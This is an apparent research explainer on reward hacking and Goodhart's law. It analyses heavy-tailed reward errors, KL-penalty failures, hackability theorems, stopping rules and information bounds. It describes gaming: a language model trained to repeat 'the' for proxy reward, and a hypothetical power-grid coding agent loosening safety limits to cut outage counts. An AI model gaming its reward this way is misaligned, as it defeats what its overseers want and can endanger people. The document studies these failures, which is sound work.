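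Most of these proofs assume that the error is independent of the true reward V, which is implausible for a learned reward model. A model that over-rewards long answers, for instance, makes its largest errors on rambling ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which dependence makes the expected true reward fall without limit as selection tightens. In their example, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is heaviest where V is lowest.

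Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two forms of dependence in detail. In one, V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, and V has the larger variance. For a high threshold m,

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>m]\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2c}\;m,$$

which reduces to the shrinkage formula when c = 0. With variances of 4 and 1, the factor is 0.71 for c = 1 and 1.0 for c = −1. Whatever the covariance, V rises without limit even though its correlation with U among the selected outcomes goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

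The condition on the variances matters because if V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so optimising the proxy lowers the true reward. The decline starts immediately because the relation between U and V is a straight line. For the same reason, no jointly normal model can produce a rise followed by a fall.

In the other case, the true reward V is exponential with mean 1, and the error X follows a power law with density proportional to x⁻ᵇ above a minimum size η. Large errors occur mainly where V is close to zero. An error of 10η typically comes with a V of around 1/100 when b = 3 and around 1/1,000 when b = 4. As the threshold m rises, the expected true reward shrinks like (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹ towards zero, the worst possible value. If the errors were independent of V, the expected true reward would instead approach 1, its average before selection.

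So in this example, heavy-tailed errors can still defeat a proxy, and normal errors are still safe under the condition on variances. But a heavier tail is not always worse, since a larger b here means a lighter tail and a faster collapse. "Strong" has different meanings in the two papers. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for cases where V goes to its minimum, so they count a light-tailed true reward with independent heavy-tailed errors as weak. They leave open the case of a heavy-tailed true reward with dependent errors.

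### Why a KL penalty can fail

So far, optimisation has meant discarding every outcome below a cut-off. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead study optimisation with a KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, they prove that the penalty can fail if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

The central step is short. Let q be the reference policy's probability of producing an outcome whose error exceeds t. Build a new policy that produces such outcomes with probability p = 1/√t, and leave the relative probabilities within each of the two groups as they were. Moving that much probability to errors above t raises the average proxy reward by at least about p·t = √t. The cost is

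$$\mathrm{KL}=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The second term vanishes as p shrinks, so the outcome depends on the first. With a power-law tail such as q = t⁻³, the first term equals 2.5·log(t)/√t, which tends to zero. With an exponential tail, q = e⁻ᵗ, it is about √t and grows as fast as the gain.

| t | Share of outputs moved above t | Proxy gain, at least about | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
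|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.22 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the policy behaves normally 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise exploits a very large error. Under a power law, this raises the proxy by 1,000 points with a KL divergence of 0.03 nats. A chi-squared penalty would grow roughly like p²/q, which increases with t here. In their proof, Kwa and colleagues move a probability of c/t rather than 1/√t, which works for every heavy-tailed distribution and raises the proxy by at least c, for any chosen constant c.

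This does not increase the true reward, V. If V is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero, whether or not V and X are independent. Kwa and colleagues call unlimited proxy reward with no improvement in true reward "catastrophic Goodhart". The construction also applies to language models, because a policy that writes text token by token can produce any distribution over finished texts.

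If the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true reward provably rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence will more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target. To test one, they used PPO to train a language model with 1 billion parameters, with a penalty that adjusted to keep the divergence near a target. They used a reward model as the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The text was still reasonable midway through training, but later it filled up with "the" while the proxy reward passed a billion.

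Clipping the reward would have prevented this, but it can create a new misspecification. If a trading program's reward is its clipped profit, for example, it gets the same reward for a huge gain as for any other gain above the upper limit, and the same penalty for a huge loss as for any other loss below the lower limit.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens included an outlier that left the shape of the tail unclear.

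Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would use about 13.4 nats of KL divergence to raise its average score by about 0.02. The same KL divergence would be enough to pick the best of more than a million ordinary answers.

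This is decent but not conclusive evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. The researchers measured the distribution of the proxy score, which doesn't strictly determine the distribution of the error, although heavy tails in V and X would have to cancel almost exactly to stay hidden. They could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A reward model trained by other methods could also have a different tail.

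The finding implies that over-optimisation shouldn't occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, yet the gold-model experiments measured it. Kwa and colleagues think it occurred because the errors depended on the true reward, since answers with large errors may have features that people dislike.

One of their examples shows how little dependence this takes. V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error at all. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of V, and no tail is heavy. Yet very high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre outcomes, the only ones with errors. Keeping outcomes with a proxy score above 1, which is the top 37%, gives an average true reward of 0.74. Raising the cut-off to 4, which keeps the top 1.8%, lowers the average to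 0.32. (Kwa and colleagues give the eventual limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, since under extreme selection the best of the mediocre outcomes win, but either way V stops far short of what the proxy promises.)

### The Bayesian reply

Decision analysts have long known a version of this problem. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that project should expect to be disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, an approach they describe as "disciplined skepticism".

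Applied to rewards, the idea is to use the posterior mean as the proxy. For each outcome o, this is W(o) = E[V(o) | data], the expected true reward given everything the designer has observed. If an optimiser chooses an outcome using only W and the data, the expected true reward of that outcome, given the data, is still its W. Selection therefore introduces no bias and causes no disappointment on average, because the expectation already accounts for all the information used to make the choice. Choosing the outcome with the highest W also gives the highest expected true reward that can be achieved with the same data.

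When every outcome's error has the same normal distribution, the correction multiplies each score by the same factor, which lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking. The correction is more useful when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose V has mean zero and variance 4. A score of 10 with an error variance of 16 shrinks to 2, while a score of 5 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 4, so the outcome with the lower raw score ranks higher.

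Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme example, in which V is normal with variance 1 and the proxy is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A score of 9 then almost certainly means a true reward of −1, and a score of −8 almost certainly means a true reward of 2. The posterior mean ranks the two correctly, whereas the raw proxy reverses them.

A posterior mean can work even with heavy tails. In the power-law column of the first table, it would assign 0.95 to an outcome with a raw score of 1.1 and only 0.54 to one with a raw score of 10, so optimising it would not favour the higher raw score. But the calculation needs a correct prior for V and a correct likelihood (the probability of the data given V). Someone who assumed a normal error with the same standard deviation would assign 0.999 to the raw score of 10 and choose the outcomes that the correct calculation avoids.

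Demski and Garrabrant call the requirement that the prior's hypotheses include the truth realizability. They add that the exact calculation is often intractable, and they doubt that a prior can account for the flaws in proposals optimised to look good under it. If the prior is wrong, the posterior mean is also a proxy with errors that optimisation can exploit.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can know the tail of the error, because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that we can't know in advance at what point optimisation becomes harmful, and they regard a strong Goodhart effect as a plausible default because the proxy leaves so many dimensions of behaviour unconstrained. Their warning about unknown tails is sound, but the mathematics doesn't establish that the harmful case is the default. The theorems cover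 particular families of distributions, and the examples with dependent errors show that tail thickness alone doesn't determine the outcome.

### Rare errors and average accuracy

A proxy could be perfect except on one outcome in a million, a worthless one that it scores above everything else. About two in every million random test pairs would include that outcome, so the proxy's measured accuracy would be almost 100%. Best-of-n with a million samples would choose that outcome 63% of the time.

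Under a KL penalty, even a small overrating can make a bad outcome likely. The optimal policy multiplies each outcome's reference probability by e^(U/β), where U is its proxy score and β is the penalty's weight, and then normalises. If the other outcomes score about zero, a bad outcome with reference probability q reaches a probability of one half when its score reaches β·log(1/q). If q is one in a million and β = 0.1, that score is about 1.4. With a gap of 1.4, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the higher-scoring outcome is preferred 80% of the time.

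For a proxy to withstand optimisation at that β, the probability that it overrates an outcome by x must fall faster than e^(−x/β) as x grows. With β = 0.1, overrating by one point has to be rarer than one outcome in 22,000, and overrating by two points rarer than one in 485 million. Underrating some good outcomes does little harm, but the proxy must hardly ever overrate bad ones by much, and a few thousand labelled pairs from the reference policy can't establish that.

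## When two reward functions rank every policy the same way

A proxy can rank every outcome correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10. One policy always produces the middle outcome. Another produces the best outcome 40% of the time and the worst outcome otherwise. The second policy has a lower expected true reward than the first (0.8 versus 1) but a higher expected proxy reward (4 versus 1), so a developer who compared them by the proxy would choose the second.

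The proxy puts the outcomes in the right order but spaces them incorrectly. Under the true reward, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes beats getting the middle one for certain only if the best has a chance above 50%. Under the proxy, any chance above 10% is enough, so the two rewards rank the gamble differently whenever the chance is between 10% and 50%. They rank all gambles over these three outcomes the same way only if the proxy equals the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

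A policy's outcome is a gamble whenever the policy samples its outputs or the environment involves chance. For example, a coding assistant can patch one line, which reliably helps a little, or rewrite the whole module, which sometimes helps a lot and sometimes breaks the code.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

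$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so a proxy that gives every policy the same return is unhackable with any true reward, though it is useless. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial, and they call two rewards equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. The interesting case would be a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. It would miss some distinctions but never reverse one.

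Such proxies can exist. In one of their examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is truly worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Whenever it scores one plan above another, the gap is at least one point, and the kitchen can at most cancel that gap in the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

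The first proxy is safe only because the robot is limited to eight plans. If the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and clean nothing else, that plan earns half a point on average under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a full point under the true reward and nothing under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these plans in opposite orders.

### Why linearity leaves so little room

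The general result depends on how often a policy takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy π records this, with later steps counting for less:

$$\eta_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a), \qquad J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\eta_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Here γ is the discount factor. In the second formula, a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by the visit frequencies, so return is linear in the occupancy measure, even though it can be a complicated function of the policy's action probabilities.

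Because return is linear in the occupancy measure, the occupancy measures that give the same return as a chosen policy under the first reward form a flat surface. The same is true under the second reward. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at the chosen policy and form a wedge where return is higher than the chosen policy's under one reward and lower under the other. If the policy set has room in every direction around the chosen policy, it contains policies in that wedge, and the pair of rewards is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore share the same surface, with higher returns on the same side. By linearity, the two rewards then rank all other policies the same way.

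Skalse and colleagues turn this into a theorem for any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on the policy set are also equivalent on it. A set is open if, for each policy in it, every small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies whose proxy return is within any fixed margin of the best. The theorem therefore still applies if we consider only policies that are already good by the proxy. It also applies if we require policies to be nearly deterministic.

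The theorem doesn't strictly cover a trained neural network. For it to apply, a language model would need to adjust its next-token probabilities independently after every possible text. The model has far fewer parameters than there are texts, so the policies it can reach contain no open subset of the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues don't settle such cases, but they show by example that some infinite policy sets without an open subset allow useful unhackable proxies and others don't.

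### Finite sets and small reversals

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues argue that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof treats the true reward as a vector and moves it gradually towards its own negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Every strict preference between policies reverses along the way, and each must become a tie first. The proxy is the reward at the point where the first tie appears.

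*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this also requires that the policies' occupancy measures don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. If the true reward ranks one policy higher, a proxy can only give the same ranking, tie them (which makes it trivial) or reverse the ranking. The correction is minor, since the occupancy measures of larger sets of policies rarely all lie on one line.

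The construction for a finite set of policies starts from the true reward, so a developer who doesn't know that reward can't use it. A training run produces only finitely many policies, but the developer doesn't know in advance which ones.

An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment can rank policies wrongly even if its reward function is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a matching theorem for learned models. If the set of policies contains an open set, and replacing the true dynamics with a learned model changes the ranking without making every policy tie, then the replacement reverses the order of at least one pair of policies. The permissive result for finite sets has no general counterpart here.

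The impossibility theorem makes no assumption about how optimisation proceeds and doesn't need unlimited optimisation. But it only establishes that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and the reversal may be tiny. Suppose the proxy in the opening example scored the outcomes 0, 1 and 2.001. The two reward functions would still be hackable, yet following the proxy from one policy to another could never lower true reward by more than 0.001. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects unhackability as too restrictive a standard for a reasonable proxy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. They note that a policy with high true reward and low proxy reward does little harm if it is so complex that training would never find it, and they suggest counting only reversals above some size.

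They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Hackability follows from the theorem for rich policy sets, since a learned reward will hardly ever match the true ranking exactly. But the theorem doesn't establish that optimising a learned reward is unsafe, because safety depends on how large the reversals are and whether training encounters them.

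### The path through the polytope

Karwowski and colleagues study the path optimisation takes. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A reward function gives a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the polytope.

The simplest useful case is a choice among three outcomes, A, B and C. The occupancy measure is then the three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle. In this example, the true rewards are 0, 3 and 2, and the proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3. Both rewards rank A last, but B is best under the true reward and C is best under the proxy. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

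| Point on the path | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Path meets a face | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Inside the triangle, the path can follow the proxy's direction exactly. This also raises the true reward, because the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90°. When A's probability reaches zero, the path can't continue in the same direction. It has to follow the edge of the triangle, moving probability from B to C, which lowers the true reward.

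Let θ be the angle between the true and proxy directions, and φ the angle between the proxy direction and the line perpendicular to the face. As Karwowski and colleagues explain, the true reward can start to fall at a face only if θ is larger than φ. In the triangle, θ is 38° and φ is 19°. This condition isn't sufficient, because the true direction may be tilted the other way, so that sliding along the face raises both rewards. On a larger polytope, the path meets one face after another and gains less proxy reward per unit of distance on each one, which leaves more room for the two rewards to diverge as optimisation continues.

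The opening example also forms a triangle, with a θ of 25°. The pair is hackable, but the optimisation path from equal probabilities meets a face with a φ of 55°, so the true reward keeps rising, from 1 at the start to 1.91 at the face and 2 at the corner. The corner is the best outcome under both rewards.

### A rule for stopping

If a developer knows an upper limit θ on the angle, the geometry gives a stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a developer should stop before the first step for which

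$$\frac{J_{1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta_{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert.$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved. On the right, MR₁ is the part of the proxy reward that lies along the polytope, which in the triangle is the proxy reward minus its average. No true reward within the angle θ can fall while the gain is at or above the limit, but at least one would fall if the gain were below it. In the example, the limit is 1.34. The path gains 2.16 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops it at the face, where the true reward along the path is highest.

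The rule can lose return because it protects against the worst true reward within the angle, whichever reward is correct. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the face would have given a return of 2.6 instead of 3.

To see how often true reward falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. In each one they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies at different distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Because the proxies were random blends, this figure can't be used as the failure rate of reward models learned from people.

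The stopping rule eliminated every fall, but often sacrificed a lot of true reward. The table shows the loss for one of the two optimisation methods tested, and the other gave similar results.

| Environment | Mean true reward lost by stopping | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

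In some runs the rule increased true reward by stopping optimisation before true reward fell. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding such a fall is essential. They also warn that if the real angle is larger than the assumed limit, the result may be as bad as optimising without the rule.

### What the angle measures

Critics of this approach object that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. In the standard stories, such as the bounty on cobras, the proxy fails completely once people enter a new regime, rather than staying roughly right while optimisation exploits a small gap. A bound on the distance between two rewards assumes that this failure doesn't happen.

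The four answers from the first section illustrate the objection. On A, B and C, length differs from quality only by a constant, so the angle between the two rewards is 0°. Adding D raises the angle to 128°. A developer who estimated the angle from labelled answers would get 0°, so the stopping rule would never halt optimisation.

The angle between two rewards is zero only if they rank every policy identically, which no measure of accuracy on the labelled answers can guarantee. Once all four answers count, the angle correctly shows that length is a terrible proxy. But it is hard to estimate in practice, because that requires true rewards for outcomes that the current policy hardly ever produces.

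The angle is also a poor predictor of how a language model behaves early in training. For a single choice, it weights every outcome equally, however rarely the reference policy produces it. At 128°, steepest ascent from equal probabilities would lower quality from the first step. In the first section, though, light optimisation under a KL penalty raised quality, because the reference policy hardly ever produced D.

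A tiny angle can also be misleading. The previous section's proxy overrates one worthless outcome in a million and is otherwise perfect. If true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its angle to the true reward is only about 0.2°, yet fully optimising it produces only the worthless outcome. A small angle prevents over-optimisation only if the developer also stops optimising in time.

### Low error and high regret

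Developers usually know a reward model's average error on some data, and want to know how much true reward they could lose by optimising it. This loss, relative to the best available policy, is called regret. Error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low error but its optimal policy has high regret.

For a single choice among outcomes, the connection is simple. Let ε be the average absolute error of the proxy on data drawn from a distribution D, and let D_min be the probability that D gives its rarest outcome. If optimising the proxy picks an outcome that is worse than the best one by g, the proxy must have overrated the first, underrated the second, or both, by at least g in total. Those errors add at least g·D_min to the average. So

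$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{D_{\min}}.$$

With 100 equally common outcomes and an average error of 0.001, regret is at most 0.1. For a fixed data distribution that covers every outcome, a low enough error therefore guarantees low regret.

The guarantee fails if the error is fixed and some outcomes can be very rare in the data. For example, if the single outcome that the proxy overrates makes up one in a million samples and gets a proxy score just above 1, the average error is about one in a million, but full optimisation gives a regret of 1, the largest possible. Text has so many possible outcomes that D_min is always tiny, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

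This is a worst case in two ways. The error has to fall on a bad outcome, and the optimiser has to find it. A KL penalty weakens the second condition. Suppose the proxy's scores span a range M, and ε is the average error on outputs from the reference policy. The optimal penalised policy can raise an outcome's probability by a factor of at most e^(M/β), so the average error on its own outputs is at most e^(M/β)·ε. Its expected proxy reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, because the reference policy pays no penalty. Together these give

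$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \big(1+e^{M/\beta}\big)\,\varepsilon,$$

where J is the expected true reward and π̂ is the optimal penalised policy. The rarest outcome no longer appears in the bound. If M is 1 and β is 1, optimisation can cost at most 3.7 times the average error. At β = 0.1, however, the factor is about 22,000. The bound also only compares the new policy with the reference policy, so it doesn't promise that optimisation achieves anything.

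The mismatch returns when the penalty is weak. In the previous section, a one-in-a-million outcome reached a probability of one half at β = 0.1. If that outcome's true reward is zero, it adds only 0.0000014 to the average error. For any fixed β, rarer bad outcomes can cause the same failure with even less average error.

A small error in a proxy reward can change which policy ranks highest over many steps, because a policy can keep returning to the state where the error occurs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment with a terminal goal, which is valuable in itself, and an instrumental goal, which is valuable for what it leads to. The proxy is correct in every state except the instrumental goal, where it gives one-twentieth of the terminal goal's reward. Pursuing the terminal goal commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state, which keeps its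 average reward low, while staying at the instrumental goal gives a small reward at every step. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal and never reaches the terminal one.

### Proxies that leave something out

Learned rewards can fail because of rare errors, but a hand-written proxy may fail because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valued attributes that compete for limited resources. The proxy rewards only some of these attributes, and an agent changes the world step by step to increase the proxy reward.

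One of their examples is a recommender system. The true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table shows a possible path that starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
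|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement. Later this becomes a bad trade, but the proxy still rewards it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, true utility can be driven below any chosen level in this way, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for it to hold.

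Without the second condition, true utility may not fall. If utility were revenue plus diversity, and their sum could not exceed 10, moving resources from one to the other would leave utility at 10. The first condition matters too, because the loss is unlimited only if the omitted attribute keeps falling and keeps freeing resources. In the recommender example, true utility stops falling at 14.1 because the squares make negative diversity use up resources too.

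Unlike the error-regret result, this theorem doesn't depend on an unlucky error or a particular optimisation algorithm, but it does assume that optimisation runs to completion. An agent that stopped halfway down the table would have reached the best possible state, and the theorem doesn't establish how soon the fall begins.

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing anything the proxy omits. True utility then changes exactly as the proxy does, provided the proxy values the included attributes correctly. In the recommender example, however, this would prevent any improvement, because increasing revenue and engagement requires resources currently used for diversity and well-being.

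Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing the proxy along the way. They measure how much utility each attribute adds per unit of resources, and show that optimising a proxy made of the attributes that add the most increases utility if the steps are small enough. This result requires that the agent not waste resources. If it could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. At the start of the table, another unit of resources adds seven times as much utility when it goes to revenue or engagement as when it goes to diversity or well-being, so the proxy includes the right attributes. When all four attributes are at 5, they add the same amount. Beyond that point diversity and well-being add more, so the original proxy is no longer the right one to optimise.

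## How much information about the true reward a fixed proxy needs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of changing the proxy during optimisation only works if someone keeps checking which attributes have become scarce. But designers often fix the proxy before they know the environment in which an agent will optimise it.

Suppose a coding agent maintains the software of a power grid and loses points for every outage. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent can reduce the count by loosening the limits. The designer can forbid this once they think of it, but another grid may offer different shortcuts, and the designer doesn't know in advance which ones. The proxy therefore has to be right about many outcomes, most of which will turn out to be impossible on any given grid. Information theory gives a lower limit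 on how much information about the true reward such a proxy must contain.

### A lower bound in bits

The calculation treats the true reward r as random, even though the designer has definite preferences. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains that the designer could write those preferences down as a program, given enough time, but doesn't know in advance which program it would be. The mutual information I(r; r̂) is the average number of bits of this uncertainty that the proxy r̂ removes. It can't exceed the length of the message from which the designer builds the proxy, whether code or a file of labels.

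The agent knows the environment perfectly and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The expected true reward of this policy can be compared with two reference values. The primordial value V̄ is the expected true reward when the agent optimises the best reward function one could choose without information about r. The contemporary value V₀ is that of the best policy one could choose without information about r or the environment, such as leaving everything alone. V₀ is normally higher, because people have arranged the world so that most ordinary behaviour does little harm. The safety threshold V† lies between the two, so an agent that falls below it does worse than the uninformed policy that defines V₀.

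An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let α be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and are also independent of what is attainable, then a proxy that reaches the threshold must satisfy

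$$I(r;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\;d\!\left(V^{\dagger}\,\Big\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right),\qquad d(a\|b)=a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the agent with the uninformed proxy gets, and d is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. No reward exceeds 1, and V† must be at least V̄ + σ̄/2.

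A simple case shows where the factor 1/α comes from. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability s, and has a true reward of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The outcomes are sorted at random into L groups, and the environment makes one randomly chosen group attainable. Each outcome then has an attainability of 1/L.

The agent produces the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score, so only the top-scoring outcome in each group matters. Let vᵢ be the probability that the top outcome in group i is safe. An uninformed proxy gives vᵢ = s, and raising this probability takes at least d(vᵢ‖s) bits about the rewards in that group. For example, if one outcome in eight is safe, making sure that the top one is safe takes 3 bits. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group is no help with the others, and the costs add up:

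$$I(r;\hat r)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{L} d(v_i\|s)\;\ge\;L\,d(\hat V\|s).$$

V̂ is the average of the vᵢ, which is also the agent's expected true reward. The second inequality holds because d is convex, so reaching a given average takes the least information when every group is equally safe. The designer has to supply the information for L good answers, although the agent will use only one.

The posterior-mean proxy doesn't escape the bound, since calculating it adds no information about the true reward.

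### From kilobytes to terabytes

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, one outcome in a hundred is safe, and attainability is one in a million. Then d(0.5‖0.01) is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. (The general theorem is looser here. The reward has a standard deviation of about 0.1, which raises the second argument of d to 0.06 and lowers the bound to 135 kilobytes.)

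That is less data than a typical phone photo contains. The table shows how the requirement could become much larger with the threshold still at 0.5.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Attainability | Bits per group | Information needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 2.3 | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 165 | 21 megabytes |
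| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 | 290 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a trillion | 165 | 21 terabytes |

The requirement grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are, but in direct proportion to how rarely each outcome is attainable.

A proxy built only from preference labels would need at least 2.3 million of them to meet even the first row's requirement of 2.3 million bits, because a label that records which of two answers is better holds at most one bit. With 300,000 labels, the expected true reward in this example could be at most about 0.125. But developers usually start a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, which must contain a lot of information about what people want. Nobody knows how many bits of that information are relevant, so we can't tell from the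 number of labels whether a real reward model meets the requirement.

The argument that the requirement is prohibitive is roughly that writing out a single outcome could take terabytes, because an outcome for a coding agent is everything it will later observe, including prompts, data and logs. Any particular outcome is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan listing millions or billions of them.

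The second step is stronger than the first. Finding a safe outcome takes about log₂(1/s) bits, where s is the fraction of histories that are safe, however long the outcome's description is. If half of all histories were safe, one bit would be enough. It would take a terabyte only if s were around 2 to the power of minus 8 trillion. The safe fraction might be that small among all possible strings of data, since nearly all of them are gibberish, but an agent couldn't bring about most of those strings.

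### When rewards carry over between outcomes

Under the theorem's independence assumption, learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about any other. But real reward models generalise, so one that has learned to penalise deleting a customer's database can also do so in thousands of histories it has never scored.

An extended version of the theorem allows limited generalisation. It divides outcomes into cells that the designer knows in advance. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, except that α is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

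How much this helps depends on which outcomes are attainable together. Suppose the environment is deterministic and a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an attainability of one in a million. If either all or none of them are attainable, the cell's attainability is also one in a million, and the proxy still needs 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the rest, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the proxy needs only 3.7 bits.

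The argument for the pessimistic answer is that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This is convincing for near-duplicates, such as two histories whose log files differ by a millisecond. But outcomes can be equally good for the same reason without being similar in other ways. A customer who wants a working website might be happy with any of a hundred designs, and an obstacle to one design may not affect another.

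If a few known features determine the true reward, a complete specification of it can be small. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, and a table that gives each combination a reward of 0 or 1 takes up 131 kilobytes. Such a proxy would be right in every environment. The hard part would be finding the right features and detecting them reliably.

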